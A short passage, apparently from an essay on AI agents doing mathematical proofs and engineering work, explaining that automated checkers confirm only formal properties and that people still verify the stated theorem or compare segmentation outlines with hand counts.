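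The checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to make sure that this statement is the theorem they meant. Even with the checker, an agent can waste days on a lemma that is false or useless. In both projects, mathematicians had already published a proof, so the agents had a plan to start from, even if parts of it needed repair.

Few engineering pipelines allow such exact checks. In the nuclei job, a program can confirm that every image has 8 bits per pixel and that the outlines don't overlap, but not that an outline follows a real nucleus. Someone still has to compare a sample of the images with counts made by hand.
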